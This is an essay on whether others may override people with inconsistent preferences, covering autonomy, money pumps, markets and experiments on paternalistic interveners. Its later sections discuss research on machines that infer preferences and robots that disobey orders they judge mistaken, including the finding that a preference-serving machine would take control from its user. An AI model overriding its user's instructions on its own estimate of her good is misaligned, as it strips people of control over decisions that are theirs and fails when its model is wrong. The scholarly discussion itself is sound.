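Suppose the car buyer's brother knows how she would resolve her circular preferences. She once told a friend that if she had to keep one car for good, it would be C, because safety matters most to her in the end. Even so, he may have no right to sign for C in her name. The usual explanation is that she is autonomous, or self-governing, and that other people have to respect this. Philosophers use "autonomy" in at least two senses, and only one of them gives any support to his signing for her.

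### Two senses of autonomy

David Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, distinguishes sovereignty from non-alienation. A person has sovereignty over a matter if it is hers to decide. She avoids alienation if she lives by her own deeper commitments. Suppose a father cares more about time with his children than about extra pay, but says yes whenever his manager offers him a weekend shift. His wife phones the manager and cancels the next one in his name. His weekend now fits his commitments better, but she has overridden his sovereignty by making a decision that was his to make.

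A person's right to make her own choices does not depend on whether those choices are coherent. A country whose tax laws contradict each other still has the right to make its own laws, and a neighbour with a more consistent tax code does not gain the right to make them instead. Similarly, a mother who refuses to ride with a son who has been drinking may go on refusing, even if he is right that her preferences are intransitive. A person needs some ability to choose before she has the right to decide for herself, which is why parents decide for toddlers, but almost every adult has enough of that ability.

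An outsider can also know what a person has decided without knowing whether her preferences are coherent. In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, Sugden (2005) describes Jane, who at 10:00 strongly prefers pasta for her evening meal and at 10:30 strongly prefers chicken. He uses the example to show that some preferences are too unstable to express a person's values. Yet someone who cooks for Jane can respect her decision by making chicken, because that is what she last asked for.

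The case for intervening is stronger if autonomy means non-alienation. Enoch thinks that autonomy makes a life better, other things being equal. If so, one person might try to increase another's autonomy, just as he might try to improve her health. On Laura Ekstrom's coherence theory of autonomy, a preference is truly a person's own when it coheres with her other preferences and with what she accepts as true. The father's taste for extra shifts clashes with much else that he wants, so on this theory, getting rid of it might make him more autonomous.

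But many inconsistencies have little to do with alienation. The car buyer cares about speed, safety and beauty, so she acts on something she values whichever car she drives. The student who would sell a mug for $7.12 but pay only $3.12 for it violates no deep commitment at either price.

### Coherence that someone else imposes

The father's wife does not change his preferences by cancelling his shift. He would still accept the next offer, so he is no more coherent than before. If coherence is what makes him autonomous, she has not made him more autonomous either.

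She could instead hire a hypnotist to remove his wish for extra shifts. That would make him coherent, but so would removing his wish to be with his children. If autonomy depended only on how well a person's attitudes fit together, either treatment would make him more autonomous. Ekstrom can avoid this result because she counts something as a preference only if the person formed it by considering what is good. The father considers nothing under hypnosis, so the resulting coherence is not his own work.

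His wife could also tell him that he has worked eleven of the last twelve weekends. If this shocks him into refusing the next shift, he has become more coherent by his own reasoning, and she has not overridden any of his choices.

An override is most plausibly a way of promoting autonomy when it is temporary. Suppose she hides his phone on Friday, and he spends the weekend with his children and realizes how much he has missed them. She took one decision from him, and he then used the time to sort out his preferences himself. But he might equally have spent the weekend worrying about money and decided to work more. If she would keep hiding the phone until he reached the conclusion she wanted, she would no longer be giving him room to make up his own mind.

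### What is wrong with overriding her?

Philosophers who think paternalism is wrong disagree about why. Their accounts are easiest to compare if the car buyer knows all about the three cars and knows that her preferences are circular. She is about to pay to exchange C for A when her brother stops her and signs for C.

Seana Shiffrin holds that a paternalist tries to take over or control what is properly for another person to judge. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi 2016) builds on her view. On this account, the brother did nothing wrong by noticing the circle, which he could do without any opinion about cars. He took over his sister's judgement when he treated her remark about safety as final, although she now wants the more beautiful car. Her inconsistency makes no difference, because the objection is that he judged for her.

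Jonathan Quong argues that paternalism wrongs a person because the paternalist acts on a low opinion of her ability to run her own life, and so denies her the standing of an equal. This objection seems weaker here, since the brother's opinion is true and his sister agrees with it. He also has inconsistencies, so finding one in her gives him no reason to think himself superior.

Enoch answers the first of these doubts with an example from Quong, as van Oosterum reports in *Paternalism and Exclusion* (2024). A friend asks for a loan that he will probably spend in a way that harms him. It is wrong to refuse him the money for that reason, even though there is nothing wrong with believing it if it is true, because he can fairly ask what business it is of the lender's. The car buyer can likewise accept that she is inconsistent and still ask what business it is of her brother's. But the insult must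 be slight in some cases, since few people would feel demeaned if a friend corrected a sum for them before they signed a cheque.

Cholbi tries to explain why some paternalistic acts are worse than others. Someone who wants a friend to be more frugal might ask her not to buy birthday presents, or might secretly disable the advertisements on her computer that tempt her to spend. The second interferes more deeply with how she makes decisions. Cholbi distinguishes three rational powers: recognition, discrimination and satisfaction. These are roughly the powers to see what might be worth having, to choose among those things, and to get what one has chosen. He thinks interfering with a power is more wrongful the more central that power is to who the person is, but that a large enough benefit can still justify it.

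On this view, the kind of inconsistency affects how strong a reason someone needs to intervene. The consumer who picks an expensive tariff because the price list confuses her already knows that she wants cheap electricity, but has trouble satisfying that preference. The car buyer has trouble choosing between speed, safety and beauty, so her brother would need a stronger reason to correct her than a friend would need to switch the consumer's tariff.

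Cholbi argues that respect for rational agency requires deference even to people who exercise it imperfectly. If only flawless reasoners were owed deference, nobody would be entitled to it. This is a reply to those who might ask why we should defer to someone who is visibly reasoning badly.

Daniel Groll imagines a doctor who treats a patient's refusal of an operation as one fact among others about what would be good for the patient. On Groll's account, the patient can complain even if the doctor gives the refusal a lot of weight, because it should have settled the matter. The son with the two beers makes the same mistake if he weighs his mother's refusal against the missed flight and the small risk of a crash.

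A person with circular preferences can still make a definite decision that others can defer to. The car buyer has said that she will take A, and her brother knows what that means. Groll's account fails only when someone's instructions conflict, as when a patient says "keep me alive whatever happens" and "no transfusions" and then loses consciousness. The doctor can't treat both instructions as decisive, so she has to use some judgement of her own.

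Groll, Enoch and Jonathan Parry all think that a person's own good can stop being a proper reason for interfering with her. According to Parry, a competent refusal makes her good inadmissible as a justification, as a court may rule evidence inadmissible. Van Oosterum thinks this is too strong. He adapts a case from Richard Arneson about Tom, a young man who is so upset by a disappointment that he wants to kill himself. Tom is competent and not mentally ill, and he knows that he will probably change his mind, but he refuses to wait. If his refusal excluded every appeal to his own good, nobody could justify stopping him for his own sake. Van Oosterum thinks it would be right to stop him, and concludes that reasons of autonomy and welfare have to be weighed against each other.

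If others may override Tom's choice, the reason is that he would lose his life, not that his preferences conflict over time. Suppose he instead wanted to shave his head and expected to regret it by the weekend. His preferences would conflict in the same way, but hardly anyone would think it right to hold him down, because he would lose only some hair.

### Is an inconsistent choice involuntary?

A soft paternalist may override the car buyer only if her choice is not voluntary enough. Feinberg held in *Harm to Self* (1986) that how voluntary a choice must be depends on what is at stake. The choice to refuse a life-saving operation must be more voluntary than the choice to buy a slice of pizza.

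Feinberg's list of factors doesn't include inconsistency, though mistaken reasoning comes close. His test is hard to apply to inconsistency because it assesses one choice at a time, and an inconsistency is a relation between several. Each of the diner's three exchanges could be calm, informed and free of coercion. An observer finds something wrong only when he considers them together, and even then he can't tell which of the three was involuntary.

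An experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, which Sugden discusses, makes the difficulty worse. People listened to an annoying sound, then considered whether to hear it again for a sum they knew came from the first three digits of their own social security number, so that 356 became $3.56. Afterwards they stated the least they would accept to hear it again. People with numbers above the median asked for 60 percent more than people with numbers below it. Sugden imagines Alan, whose number begins with 204 and who asks for $3.55, and Betty, whose number begins with 835 and who asks for $5.76, though neither answer is irrational by itself.

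A soft paternalist who says the digits made both answers less than voluntary would have to say the same about many ordinary choices. According to Sugden, someone who faces the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes has about a 25 percent chance of choosing differently the second time. If such instability were enough to make a choice involuntary, soft paternalism would hardly limit interference.

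More plausibly, an inconsistency is sometimes a symptom of something that does reduce voluntariness. The diner may not realize that the third trade will bring back the mushroom slice. In that case she is like Mill's man at the bridge, and a bystander may stop her long enough to tell her. If she then says she doesn't mind losing a cent, a soft paternalist has to let her continue. Similarly, if a patient contradicts himself because he has a fever, his doctor may be right to wait. But the ignorance or the fever would justify the same response to someone whose preferences were consistent.

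*The Duty Against Paternalism* rejects the idea behind soft paternalism altogether and argues that liberals should protect freedom rather than autonomy. Only rational creatures can be autonomous, but children and even animals can be free, and their freedom is worth protecting when they choose badly. This view has an awkward consequence. A toddler who runs towards a road can't consent to a rescue, so the conviction that an adult may grab him has to rest on the good consequences of doing so, not on liberal principles. Someone who accepts this could still rescue the toddler, and could override an incoherent adult on the same grounds, but couldn't claim that the adult's incoherence left her with no freedom to violate.

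### Letting people defeat their own goals

In a post for Cambridge University Press's blog, the philosopher Sarah Conly disputes the assumption that respect requires people not to interfere with one another's choices. She points out that people often eat, smoke or borrow in ways that ruin their own plans. If someone clearly wants to be healthy and solvent, and is about to do something that will make both impossible, it is hard to see how letting him do it shows respect for him. Conly rejects the usual defence, that he could have avoided the mistake by thinking harder, because psychologists have found such mistakes to be natural and predictable. She concludes that people should help one another even when this means coercion.

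Money pumps seem to support Conly. The diner wants to keep her cent, and none of her other preferences gives her a reason to give it up for nothing, so someone who stops the whole series of trades is not imposing a goal she lacks. Many of Conly's cases have a similar structure. A smoker may have a reason to want each cigarette and still get a disease that no single cigarette seemed to bring closer.

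Sugden, in *Disengaging liberalism from rationality*, gives what may be the best reply, though he directs it at other economists. Suppose a woman in a café chooses a cream doughnut over a kiwi fruit. She hasn't necessarily made a mistake, even though a lifetime of doughnuts would be bad for her, because she can want to be healthy and still think this doughnut is worth having. Her general goal of being healthy doesn't show how much pleasure she would give up for it, so an intervener who takes the doughnut away is deciding that for her.

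Conly could answer that the woman will reason the same way every day and defeat her goal by Christmas. Sometimes this is right, and the harm may be bad enough to outweigh the interference. But the intervener needs evidence about the whole series, such as how many doughnuts she eats and how they affect her. He then has to choose a remedy. If he bans doughnuts, he also overrides people who aren't defeating their own goals, including those who eat two a year and those who have considered the risks and would rather have the doughnuts.

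Conly's argument therefore works best where a person has one clear goal, her choice makes it unattainable, and she gets nothing in return that she values. A dealer's victim fits this description if she values none of the exchanges for its own sake. The car buyer doesn't fit it, because whichever car she gets serves one of her goals and sets back another.

### Acting for someone's true self

The intervener can also defend himself by using Ben-Moshe's distinction between internal and external paternalism. An external paternalist judges a person by other people's values, while an internal paternalist judges her by the values of her own true or ideal self. The internal paternalist can therefore say that he is helping her get what she really wants.

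Ben-Moshe discusses Mr. R., a married father of three who is thrown from a horse. He will be paralysed from the neck down and need a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days later, with full capacity to decide, he asks his doctors to disconnect it. But two years earlier he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition, because she and the children mattered most to him. An intern argues that the hospital should refuse his request because he is not himself.

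The intern is appealing to Mr. R.'s true self, which Ben-Moshe defines as the stable and coherent values most central to a person's outlook. The evidence for it lies mostly in Mr. R.'s past. An ideal self is the same person, but more imaginative or more coherent, and the evidence for it is a guess about his future. If Mr. R. asked to be disconnected at once but also said he most wanted to see his daughter give birth next month, that conflict would be a reason to suspect his ideal self would disagree with his request.

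One objection is that Mr. R. might resent being kept alive for the sake of a self he doesn't recognize as much as for the sake of someone else's religion. Ben-Moshe answers that the two cases differ if Mr. R. could come to accept that self's authority. Since a blow to the head might also make him accept it, Ben-Moshe adds that Mr. R. must be able to get there by deliberating from the values he has now. Under that condition, Ben-Moshe says, the intervener respects Mr. R.'s authority over his own values.

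But Mr. R. is awake and able to reason, so his doctors can find out where his deliberation leads. They can remind him of what he told his wife and ask how his request fits with seeing his grandchild. He might decide to wait a month, or he might say that two years ago he was only imagining paralysis and now he knows what it is like. If he thinks it over and still wants to be disconnected, his doctors have evidence that deliberation does not lead him to the values they attributed to him. Ben-Moshe allows that paternalism would hardly be necessary if Mr. R. could work through the question immediately, but thinks he may be too preoccupied with his injuries to do so. That supports giving him time, but it supports a permanent refusal only if the intern can predict his conclusion better than he can, and she can't predict it from a contradiction between his statements.

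### Joe's lottery ticket

Sugden rejects an assumption behind the defences of intervention considered so far, that inconsistent choices are a problem for the person who makes them. He describes going into a shop for a newspaper on a hot day and noticing some chilled drinks. He is thirsty but dislikes sweet drinks, can't tell which feeling is stronger, and buys a can. He would not have bought it if the cans had been on a lower shelf. He knows his preference is unstable, but he still values being able to act on it.

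He tests this attitude on a person who loses money through it. Joe can buy a lottery ticket for £11 with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000, and he can later sell it back for £9. When Joe is unhappy he likes risk and values the ticket at more than £11, and when he is happy he values it at less than £9. His mood at each stage is a matter of chance. If he buys while unhappy and sells while happy, he loses £2 and gains nothing.

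Joe is unhappy when the ticket goes on sale. Not buying is worth 0 to him in either mood, and buying and then selling is worth −1. Buying and keeping the ticket is worth 2 to him when he is unhappy and −2 when he is happy. A guardian could leave him free, forbid him to sell, or forbid him to buy.

| What Joe may do | Value by his unhappy preferences | Value by his happy preferences |
|---|---|---|
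| Buy, and later sell or keep | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Buy, but not sell | 2 | −2 |
| Not buy at all | 0 | 0 |

The first row assumes that Joe has an even chance of being happy at the second stage and sells if he is. Freedom is never the best arrangement by Joe's preferences in either mood, or by any weighted average of the two, so a guardian who wanted to satisfy his preferences would always have a reason to restrict him.

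Sugden objects that this calculation leaves out Joe himself, the man who is unhappy on one day and happy on another. Joe bought when he wanted to buy, and later sold when he wanted to sell. He can regard both as his own actions without blaming either on a weak or alien self. If he values being able to do what he wants when he wants it, he has the most of that ability when he is free to do both.

Sugden states this idea as a formal rule. One set of options is at least as good as another if, for everything in the second, the first contains something that Joe would rank at least as high in any mood. At the second stage, being free to sell or keep the ticket is better than having to keep it, because he might want to sell. So being free to buy and then sell or keep the ticket is better than being free only to buy, which is better than not being allowed to buy.

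The rule gives this result because it is applied to the second stage separately. By then Joe can no longer choose never to have bought the ticket, so selling it is compared only with keeping it. Someone who compares complete histories can object that in both moods Joe would rather have kept his £2. Gustafsson also held that a choice should depend only on the options still available, but he used this idea to show that some preferences are irrational. Sugden uses it to show why a person might want to be free to act on those preferences.

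Sugden says he is speaking for himself and others may not share his attitude. He also allows exceptions. Someone who enjoys drinking in moderation might support a law against making serious long-term decisions while drunk, because he disowns in advance what he might want then. If Joe disowned his unhappy moods in the same way, the argument would give him no reason to want the freedom to buy.

### What competition does to a money pump

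Sugden's case for markets extends this argument from one person to everyone who trades. As a contractarian, he looks for arrangements that each person can value from her own point of view, rather than for what is best for society as a whole. Each party to a voluntary exchange gets something she wants more, at the time, than what she gives up. Markets therefore offer mutual advantage, which people can value even if their preferences are incoherent.

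Competition between dealers can protect an inconsistent agent from money pumps, which look like a serious problem for this view. The standard examples have only one dealer. Take Grace's shopper, who would sell an apple for $1 and buy one for $2. A lone dealer gains a dollar every time she sells him an apple and buys it back. A second dealer can offer to buy her apples at $1.10 and sell them at $1.90, and still make a profit. A third can offer her even better prices. If we ignore the dealers' costs, the competition ends when apples have a single price, say $1.50. She can then sell an apple and buy it back without losing anything.

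Sugden (2004) models an economy in which rational traders compete to profit from consumers who are not rational. He suggests that his result can be interpreted as showing that the overall effects of money pumps are benign in a competitive environment. The traders look for people to exploit, and their competition produces a single price at which nobody can be pumped.

*Disengaging liberalism from rationality* explains a stronger theorem. In a competitive market, any group of people can make any exchanges they might want among themselves, as long as no exchange costs one of them more than she would pay elsewhere in the market. Suppose apples cost $1.50 and loaves cost $3, and a baker offers a customer one loaf for three apples. The customer would be giving up $4.50 worth of apples, so she would do better to sell two of them and buy a loaf. If the baker asks for two apples instead, neither of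 them gains any market value, and each could make the same exchange with anyone else at market prices. So they can already make every exchange in the market that neither would have reason to refuse. The proof doesn't require their preferences to be consistent.

The theorem requires that nobody wants a deal when a plainly cheaper one is available. Consumers who choose an expensive tariff for the same electricity break this condition, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden themselves accept that those consumers have made a mistake. The theorem therefore doesn't protect people who can't find the best price. It also doesn't protect a diner whose waiter has no competitors, though it suggests that a second waiter might help her more than a guardian would.

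Competition doesn't prevent losses over time either. Joe may buy at today's price and sell at tomorrow's lower one. The theorem covers this case only because it treats each period separately, as Sugden's rule did for the lottery ticket.

McQuillin and Sugden (2012), in *How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences*, study what happens when people's preferences change predictably. Sugden's *Paternalism and entrepreneurship* gives a simple two-period version. Each person starts with one unit of wine and one unit of money, which stands for everything else, and can store both. In the first period, everyone gives money three times the weight of wine and expects to do the same in the second. But in the second period, everyone gives wine three times the weight of money.

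If nobody looks ahead, each person consumes half a unit of each good in each period. The price of wine starts at 1/3 and then rises to 3, because everyone wants more wine and nobody wants to sell. A trader who foresaw this could buy wine early and sell it late. If many traders did so, both prices would move to 1, and consumption would change.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| No traders who look ahead | 0.5 money, 0.5 wine | 0.5 money, 0.5 wine |
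| Competing traders | 0.75 money, 0.25 wine | 0.25 money, 0.75 wine |

In Sugden's model, the traders give people more wine when they want it. This raises utility from −0.69 to −0.56 by people's second-period preferences, but by their first-period preferences it lowers the utility of the two periods together from −0.69 to −0.84. Everyone would therefore vote in the first period to ban the traders, but would be glad in the second if the ban had failed.

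Sugden accepts that markets favour what people want at the time over what they planned, and he thinks this is often good. He imagines planning to garden on Saturday, then going to a seaside café instead because the day is sunny. The café still has crab sandwiches because its owner guessed on Friday that people like him would come. The example is persuasive for small changes of plan like this one, but someone who planned to stop drinking may not be grateful to a trader who stocked wine in case they changed their mind.

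Economists also worry about firms that create the wants they satisfy. George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, in *Phishing for Phools* (2015), give the example of Cinnabon, which sells cinnamon buns in airports, where the smell reaches tired travellers. Sugden replies that a delayed traveller may be glad to find a bun when he wants one, even if the smell made him want it. He thinks persuasion without deception is a normal part of life in a free society, including in politics and religion. But his argument depends on what the traveller values, and a traveller who has asked his friends to keep him away from cakes would probably value the stall less.

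Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, objects more generally that Sugden gives up too much by judging only a person's opportunities instead of judging outcomes by her own interests. An economist can follow Bernheim and Rangel in ranking the outcomes on which her choices agree and leaving the rest unranked. For Joe, losing £2 would be worse than never having bought the ticket, since he would think so in either mood, but keeping the ticket would be neither better nor worse than not buying it. Sugden maintains in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* that opportunity comes before welfare in his contractarian approach.

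Thoma points out that people can have reasons to defer to someone's wishes even if those wishes don't determine what is good for her. They may value her autonomy, or doubt that they know her good better than she does. So Thoma doesn't infer that anyone may interfere with Joe. An economist who agreed with her could count the £2 as a loss to Joe and still leave him free to buy the ticket and sell it.

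## How far does the case of an ideal agent carry over to human beings?

A woman is choosing between two pension plans that carry the same risk. She prefers the first when the fees are listed in a brochure as percentages and the second when the same fees are listed in dollars. Suppose an intervener is coherent, knows how both plans will perform, wants only what is good for her, and is certain that all she wants from a pension is money. The first plan will pay her $200 a month more, so he switches her to it. She may object that the decision was hers to make, but she can't complain about the result.

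The case for overriding her is about as strong as it could be, but it rests on four assumptions about the intervener that are seldom true of people. If he isn't certain what she wants, she may prefer the second plan because it doesn't invest in tobacco. If he is badly informed, he may be wrong about which plan pays more. If he earns a commission on the first plan, he may want it for his own sake. And if he is incoherent, his recommendation may change with the brochure, as her preference did.

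Most of the benefit comes from the intervener's knowledge of the plans and of her, and his own coherence matters least. Even an incoherent intervener can help her if he knows about the $200, and being coherent would not stop him from harming her if he had the wrong figures.

### What an ideal self would advise

Some philosophers use an imagined ideal self to explain what is good for a person. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated, and milk would be hard for him to digest. Lonnie-Plus is the same man with full and vivid knowledge of his condition and no errors in his reasoning. He would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. On Railton's account, what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want determines what is in Lonnie's interest.

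Michael Smith gives a similar account of reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He holds that a person has reason to do whatever a fully rational version of herself would want her to do in her actual situation. For Smith, being fully rational includes making one's desires as coherent as possible, so his theory seems especially useful to someone who wants to correct an inconsistency.

An ideal self might advise the actual person to do something it would not do itself. Smith uses Gary Watson's example of a squash player who has just lost badly and wants to hit his opponent with his racket. A fully rational player would feel no such urge and would walk over to shake hands. But if the actual player walked over, he might lose control and hit his opponent, so his rational self would advise him to leave the court. Similarly, an ideal Professor Procrastinate would accept the review but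 would advise the actual one to decline it. An intervener should therefore make someone do what an ideal agent would advise, rather than what an ideal agent would do.

Connie Rosati doubts that an ideal self would have the authority to say what is good for someone. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), she argues that a person can't take in every possible life and remain one person with a single point of view. Someone may have to see the world with faith to know what it is like to be devout, and without it to know what it is like to be a sceptic. Living both lives would change them, perhaps in ways that depended on which came first.

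Even if such a self were possible, the actual person could ask why its wishes should matter to her. An ideal self that had heard all the world's music might find her local choir unbearable, but that is hardly a reason for her to stop enjoying it. Rosati later answered that an ideal self has authority over a person only if, when thinking calmly and clearly, she would herself accept that its wishes should count. An intervener who appeals to an ideal self that she rejects would then have no claim to speak for her good.

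None of these theories covers what other people may do. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, but he might also want nobody to force them on him. To find out whether a friend may pour away the milk, we would have to ask Lonnie-Plus about the friend's action as well as the drink. He could well answer that the friend should just tell Lonnie that he is dehydrated.

A person can also decide to follow someone who reasons better than she does. In *A Contextualist Decision Theory*, Afroogh (2021) argues that rationality demands more precision when more is at stake. In his example, a non-ideal agent can rely on her own rough judgement when she bets on a lottery in which she can win only about ten dollars. But if she has to choose the best option for her daughter's heart transplant, Afroogh thinks the only rational decision is to consult ideal agents and follow them.

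In this example, the mother recognizes that the stakes are high, looks for advice and decides to follow it. Afroogh adds that someone who can't work out what to do can rationally suspend the decision. He doesn't argue that surgeons may operate on the daughter if the mother refuses to consult them. Surgeons also aren't ideal agents in his sense, since their preferences are presumably as inconsistent as other people's. The mother has good reason to follow their advice because they know about hearts.

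### The same behaviour, opposite preferences

An intervener who has to work out what a person wants will usually start with that person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could learn a person's preferences from her behaviour. They explained the behaviour using a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much she values it. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all her skills, biases and mistakes. The machine observes only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

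Suppose a man takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is for rain. He may want to stay dry and plan well. He may want to get wet but plan so badly that he always does the opposite of what would serve him. Or he may not care and carry the umbrella out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour. Watching him for longer wouldn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already has a full description of what the person would do in every situation. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone doesn't rule out any preferences.

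Choosing the simplest explanation wouldn't help the machine distinguish a rational person from someone who wants the exact opposite and always fails to get it, even though the second explanation seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If R is the man's reward function and p is his planner, the opposite explanation consists of −R and a planner −p that looks for the lowest reward instead of the highest. The two minus signs cancel out, so the behaviour is the same, and they add very little to the program's length.

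The third explanation, which gives the man no preferences, is among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a sensible account of a human being would be longer because it would have to record the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what the person would pay for wine or chocolate. Their proofs assume a programming language that can briefly express operations like adding a minus sign, as most ordinary languages can.

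A more realistic example comes from poker. Alice has a full house, which only one unlikely hand would beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want his money and believe she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing a large sum to him, and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. Someone who had watched her in other games could probably tell which, but only by relying on assumptions about how people think.

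Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People must share many of them, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Asking a person what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and someone has to assume that she means it. That assumption is reasonable, and it rules out the man who secretly wants to get wet. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that a machine could try to learn people's biases along with their preferences, but could still get them wrong without some prior limit on the errors people might make.

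Intervention is hardest to justify where people's assumptions differ. Almost everyone would agree that the man wants to stay dry, but not everyone would agree that the woman who counted losses double made a mistake when she refused her bet.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider what a machine would do with an irrational person once it had settled on her reward function. They define overriding her preferences as putting her in a situation where her behaviour serves those preferences badly, as a manipulative advertisement might. This definition is unusual because it implies that a machine also overrides an irrational person by failing to make her rational. They conclude that a machine that best served her preferences would take control away from her. This is unsurprising, since nothing in the calculation counts against taking control. They acknowledge in a footnote that their model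 doesn't yet capture "self-determination".

### When an estimate beats an order

The conclusion about taking control extends an argument in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). In the paper's model, a person gives a robot a series of orders, and each time it can obey or do something else. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for her, but only she knows what that is. How good an option is for her depends on its features and the weight she gives to each feature. The robot can observe the features and estimates the weights from her orders. It assumes that she usually orders the better option but makes mistakes more often when the options are close in value.

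Suppose a person chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(Q/β), where Q is the option's value to her and β measures how error-prone she is. If she orders tea or coffee every morning, tea is always worth 1 more to her than coffee, and β is 1, then she orders tea with probability e/(e + 1), or on about 73 mornings in 100. An obedient assistant brings her coffee on the other 27. An assistant who has learnt from her earlier orders that she prefers tea brings her tea every morning, which leaves her better off than the obedient assistant does by an average of 0.27 a morning.

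Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, because it chooses whatever has the highest expected value given everything it knows, and obeying is always one of its options. They also prove that it obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying her, though it also learns more slowly because her orders are less informative.

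This guarantee depends on the robot having the right model of the woman. Suppose she never makes a mistake. She prefers coffee by 1 after a bad night and tea by 1 after a good one, and she sleeps badly on 27 nights in 100. Her orders look the same as before to an assistant who doesn't know how she slept. He treats each order for coffee as a slip and brings her tea.

| | She slips on 27 mornings | She wants coffee on 27 mornings |
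|---|---|---|
| What she orders | 73 teas, 27 coffees | 73 teas, 27 coffees |
| What the assistant brings | 100 teas | 100 teas |
| Effect of overriding her | Gains 27 | Loses 27 |

Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations. When they left features that mattered to the person out of the robot's model, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. When they added features that didn't matter, the robot obeyed more often than it needed to but still did better than the obedient one. An assistant who doesn't know whether sleep matters would therefore do better to allow for it than to ignore it.

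They also tested a safeguard. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether each one, taken by itself, makes sense under its model. If too many don't, it keeps obeying. This helped when features were missing and did no harm in the long run when they weren't. But it wouldn't help the assistant, since a single order for coffee makes sense to someone who ignores sleep.

The robot in the model assumes that its owner has consistent preferences and sometimes fails to follow them, so the model doesn't describe the inconsistencies that money pumps exploit. The diner's circular preferences aren't slips, and no set of fixed weights on the features of the pizzas would produce them. A robot that watched her would still fit a consistent ranking to her choices and treat those that didn't fit as errors. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people's mistakes aren't random in the way the model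 assumes, and recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

### What an intervener would have to know

Governments face the same difficulty with many people at once. In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009), the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that policymakers who want to correct people's biases lack the knowledge to do so. Rizzo and Whitman build on Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners can't gather the knowledge scattered among the people in an economy.

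Policymakers would need to know what people really prefer. Someone may choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. Paternalists usually treat the patient choice as her real preference and the impatient one as a failure of self-control. Rizzo and Whitman object that the inconsistency doesn't show this. She could become consistent by being patient both times or impatient both times, and she might prefer something in between.

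Policymakers would also need to know how strong the bias is and what people already do about it. Suppose a man would eat four bars of chocolate a week if he kept them at home, but thinks two would be right for him, so he keeps none at home and eats two. A government that knows only about his weakness might impose a tax that cuts him to one. Or the tax might lead him to start keeping chocolate at home again, because he now relies on the price to restrain him. Rizzo and Whitman add that biases can offset one another, as they did for the homeowner with the burst pipe, and that people differ in how biased they are. A tax that suits the average person may be too high for someone with no bias and too low for someone with a strong one.

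A relative has some of this knowledge. The man's wife knows about his rule and can see whether he keeps to it, so she is better placed than a government to judge whether he needs help, and to ask him. But relatives often have a stake in the outcome, which officials who set a tax on chocolate mostly don't.

### How people intervene

In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) ran an experiment in which people decided which options a stranger could choose from. The options were sums of money paid at different times, so an impatient chooser could take less money to get it sooner. The interveners often removed the impatient options, although they could have given advice instead, and they believed that removing them made the choosers better off.

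They did so even when every payment lay in the future. Economists who distrust impatient choices usually worry that people are tempted by money they can have at once. Without that temptation, common methods in behavioural welfare economics would let the choice stand. So the interveners weren't just protecting people from temptation.

In an earlier version, *Projective Paternalism* (2019), the three economists compared possible motives for intervening. An intervener might correct other people's mistakes as a well-informed planner would, remove options that she wishes she could resist herself, or try to make others live up to her own ideals. The last motive best explained what the interveners did. Suppose an intervener thinks people should save, but often spends her money at once. She would remove the impatient option because she admires patience, even if the person choosing had no wish to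 be patient. People's decisions in the laboratory also predicted whether they supported real paternalistic policies.

Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, studied how interventions depend on what the chooser knows. The chooser had to pick either a guaranteed sum or a lottery that was worth €1 more on average but had a 20 percent chance of paying nothing. A second person, the intervener, knew these odds and could let the chooser decide or impose one of the options. Her own pay didn't depend on the result. In the first experiment, the chooser either saw between zero and a thousand draws from the lottery before deciding or learnt the exact odds. The 300 interveners, all students in Cologne, imposed an option less often the more the chooser knew.

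The second experiment had 600 interveners from Cologne and Maastricht.

| What the chooser would know about the odds | Interveners who imposed an option |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% |
| The exact odds | 8% |
| Either nothing or the exact odds, with equal chances | 31% |

Most people left even the uninformed chooser alone, and full information reduced interventions by almost two thirds. This fits Mill's view that ignorance can justify stopping someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. Grossmann could not explain why more people intervened when the chooser might be informed than when he was certainly uninformed.

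On Mill's view, an intervener should also impose whatever the person would have chosen if he had known the facts. Grossmann tested this by telling interveners what an uninformed chooser had said he would pick at the actual odds. Interveners were about 25 percentage points more likely to impose the certain sum if the chooser would have wanted it. But their own preferences also seemed to matter, and Grossmann could not rule out that they mattered just as much. He estimated the weight that interveners gave to their own preference, where 0 would mean that only the chooser's counted. It was about 0.29 when they didn't know what the chooser wanted and 0.43 when they did. Both estimates are imprecise, but neither is compatible with 0.

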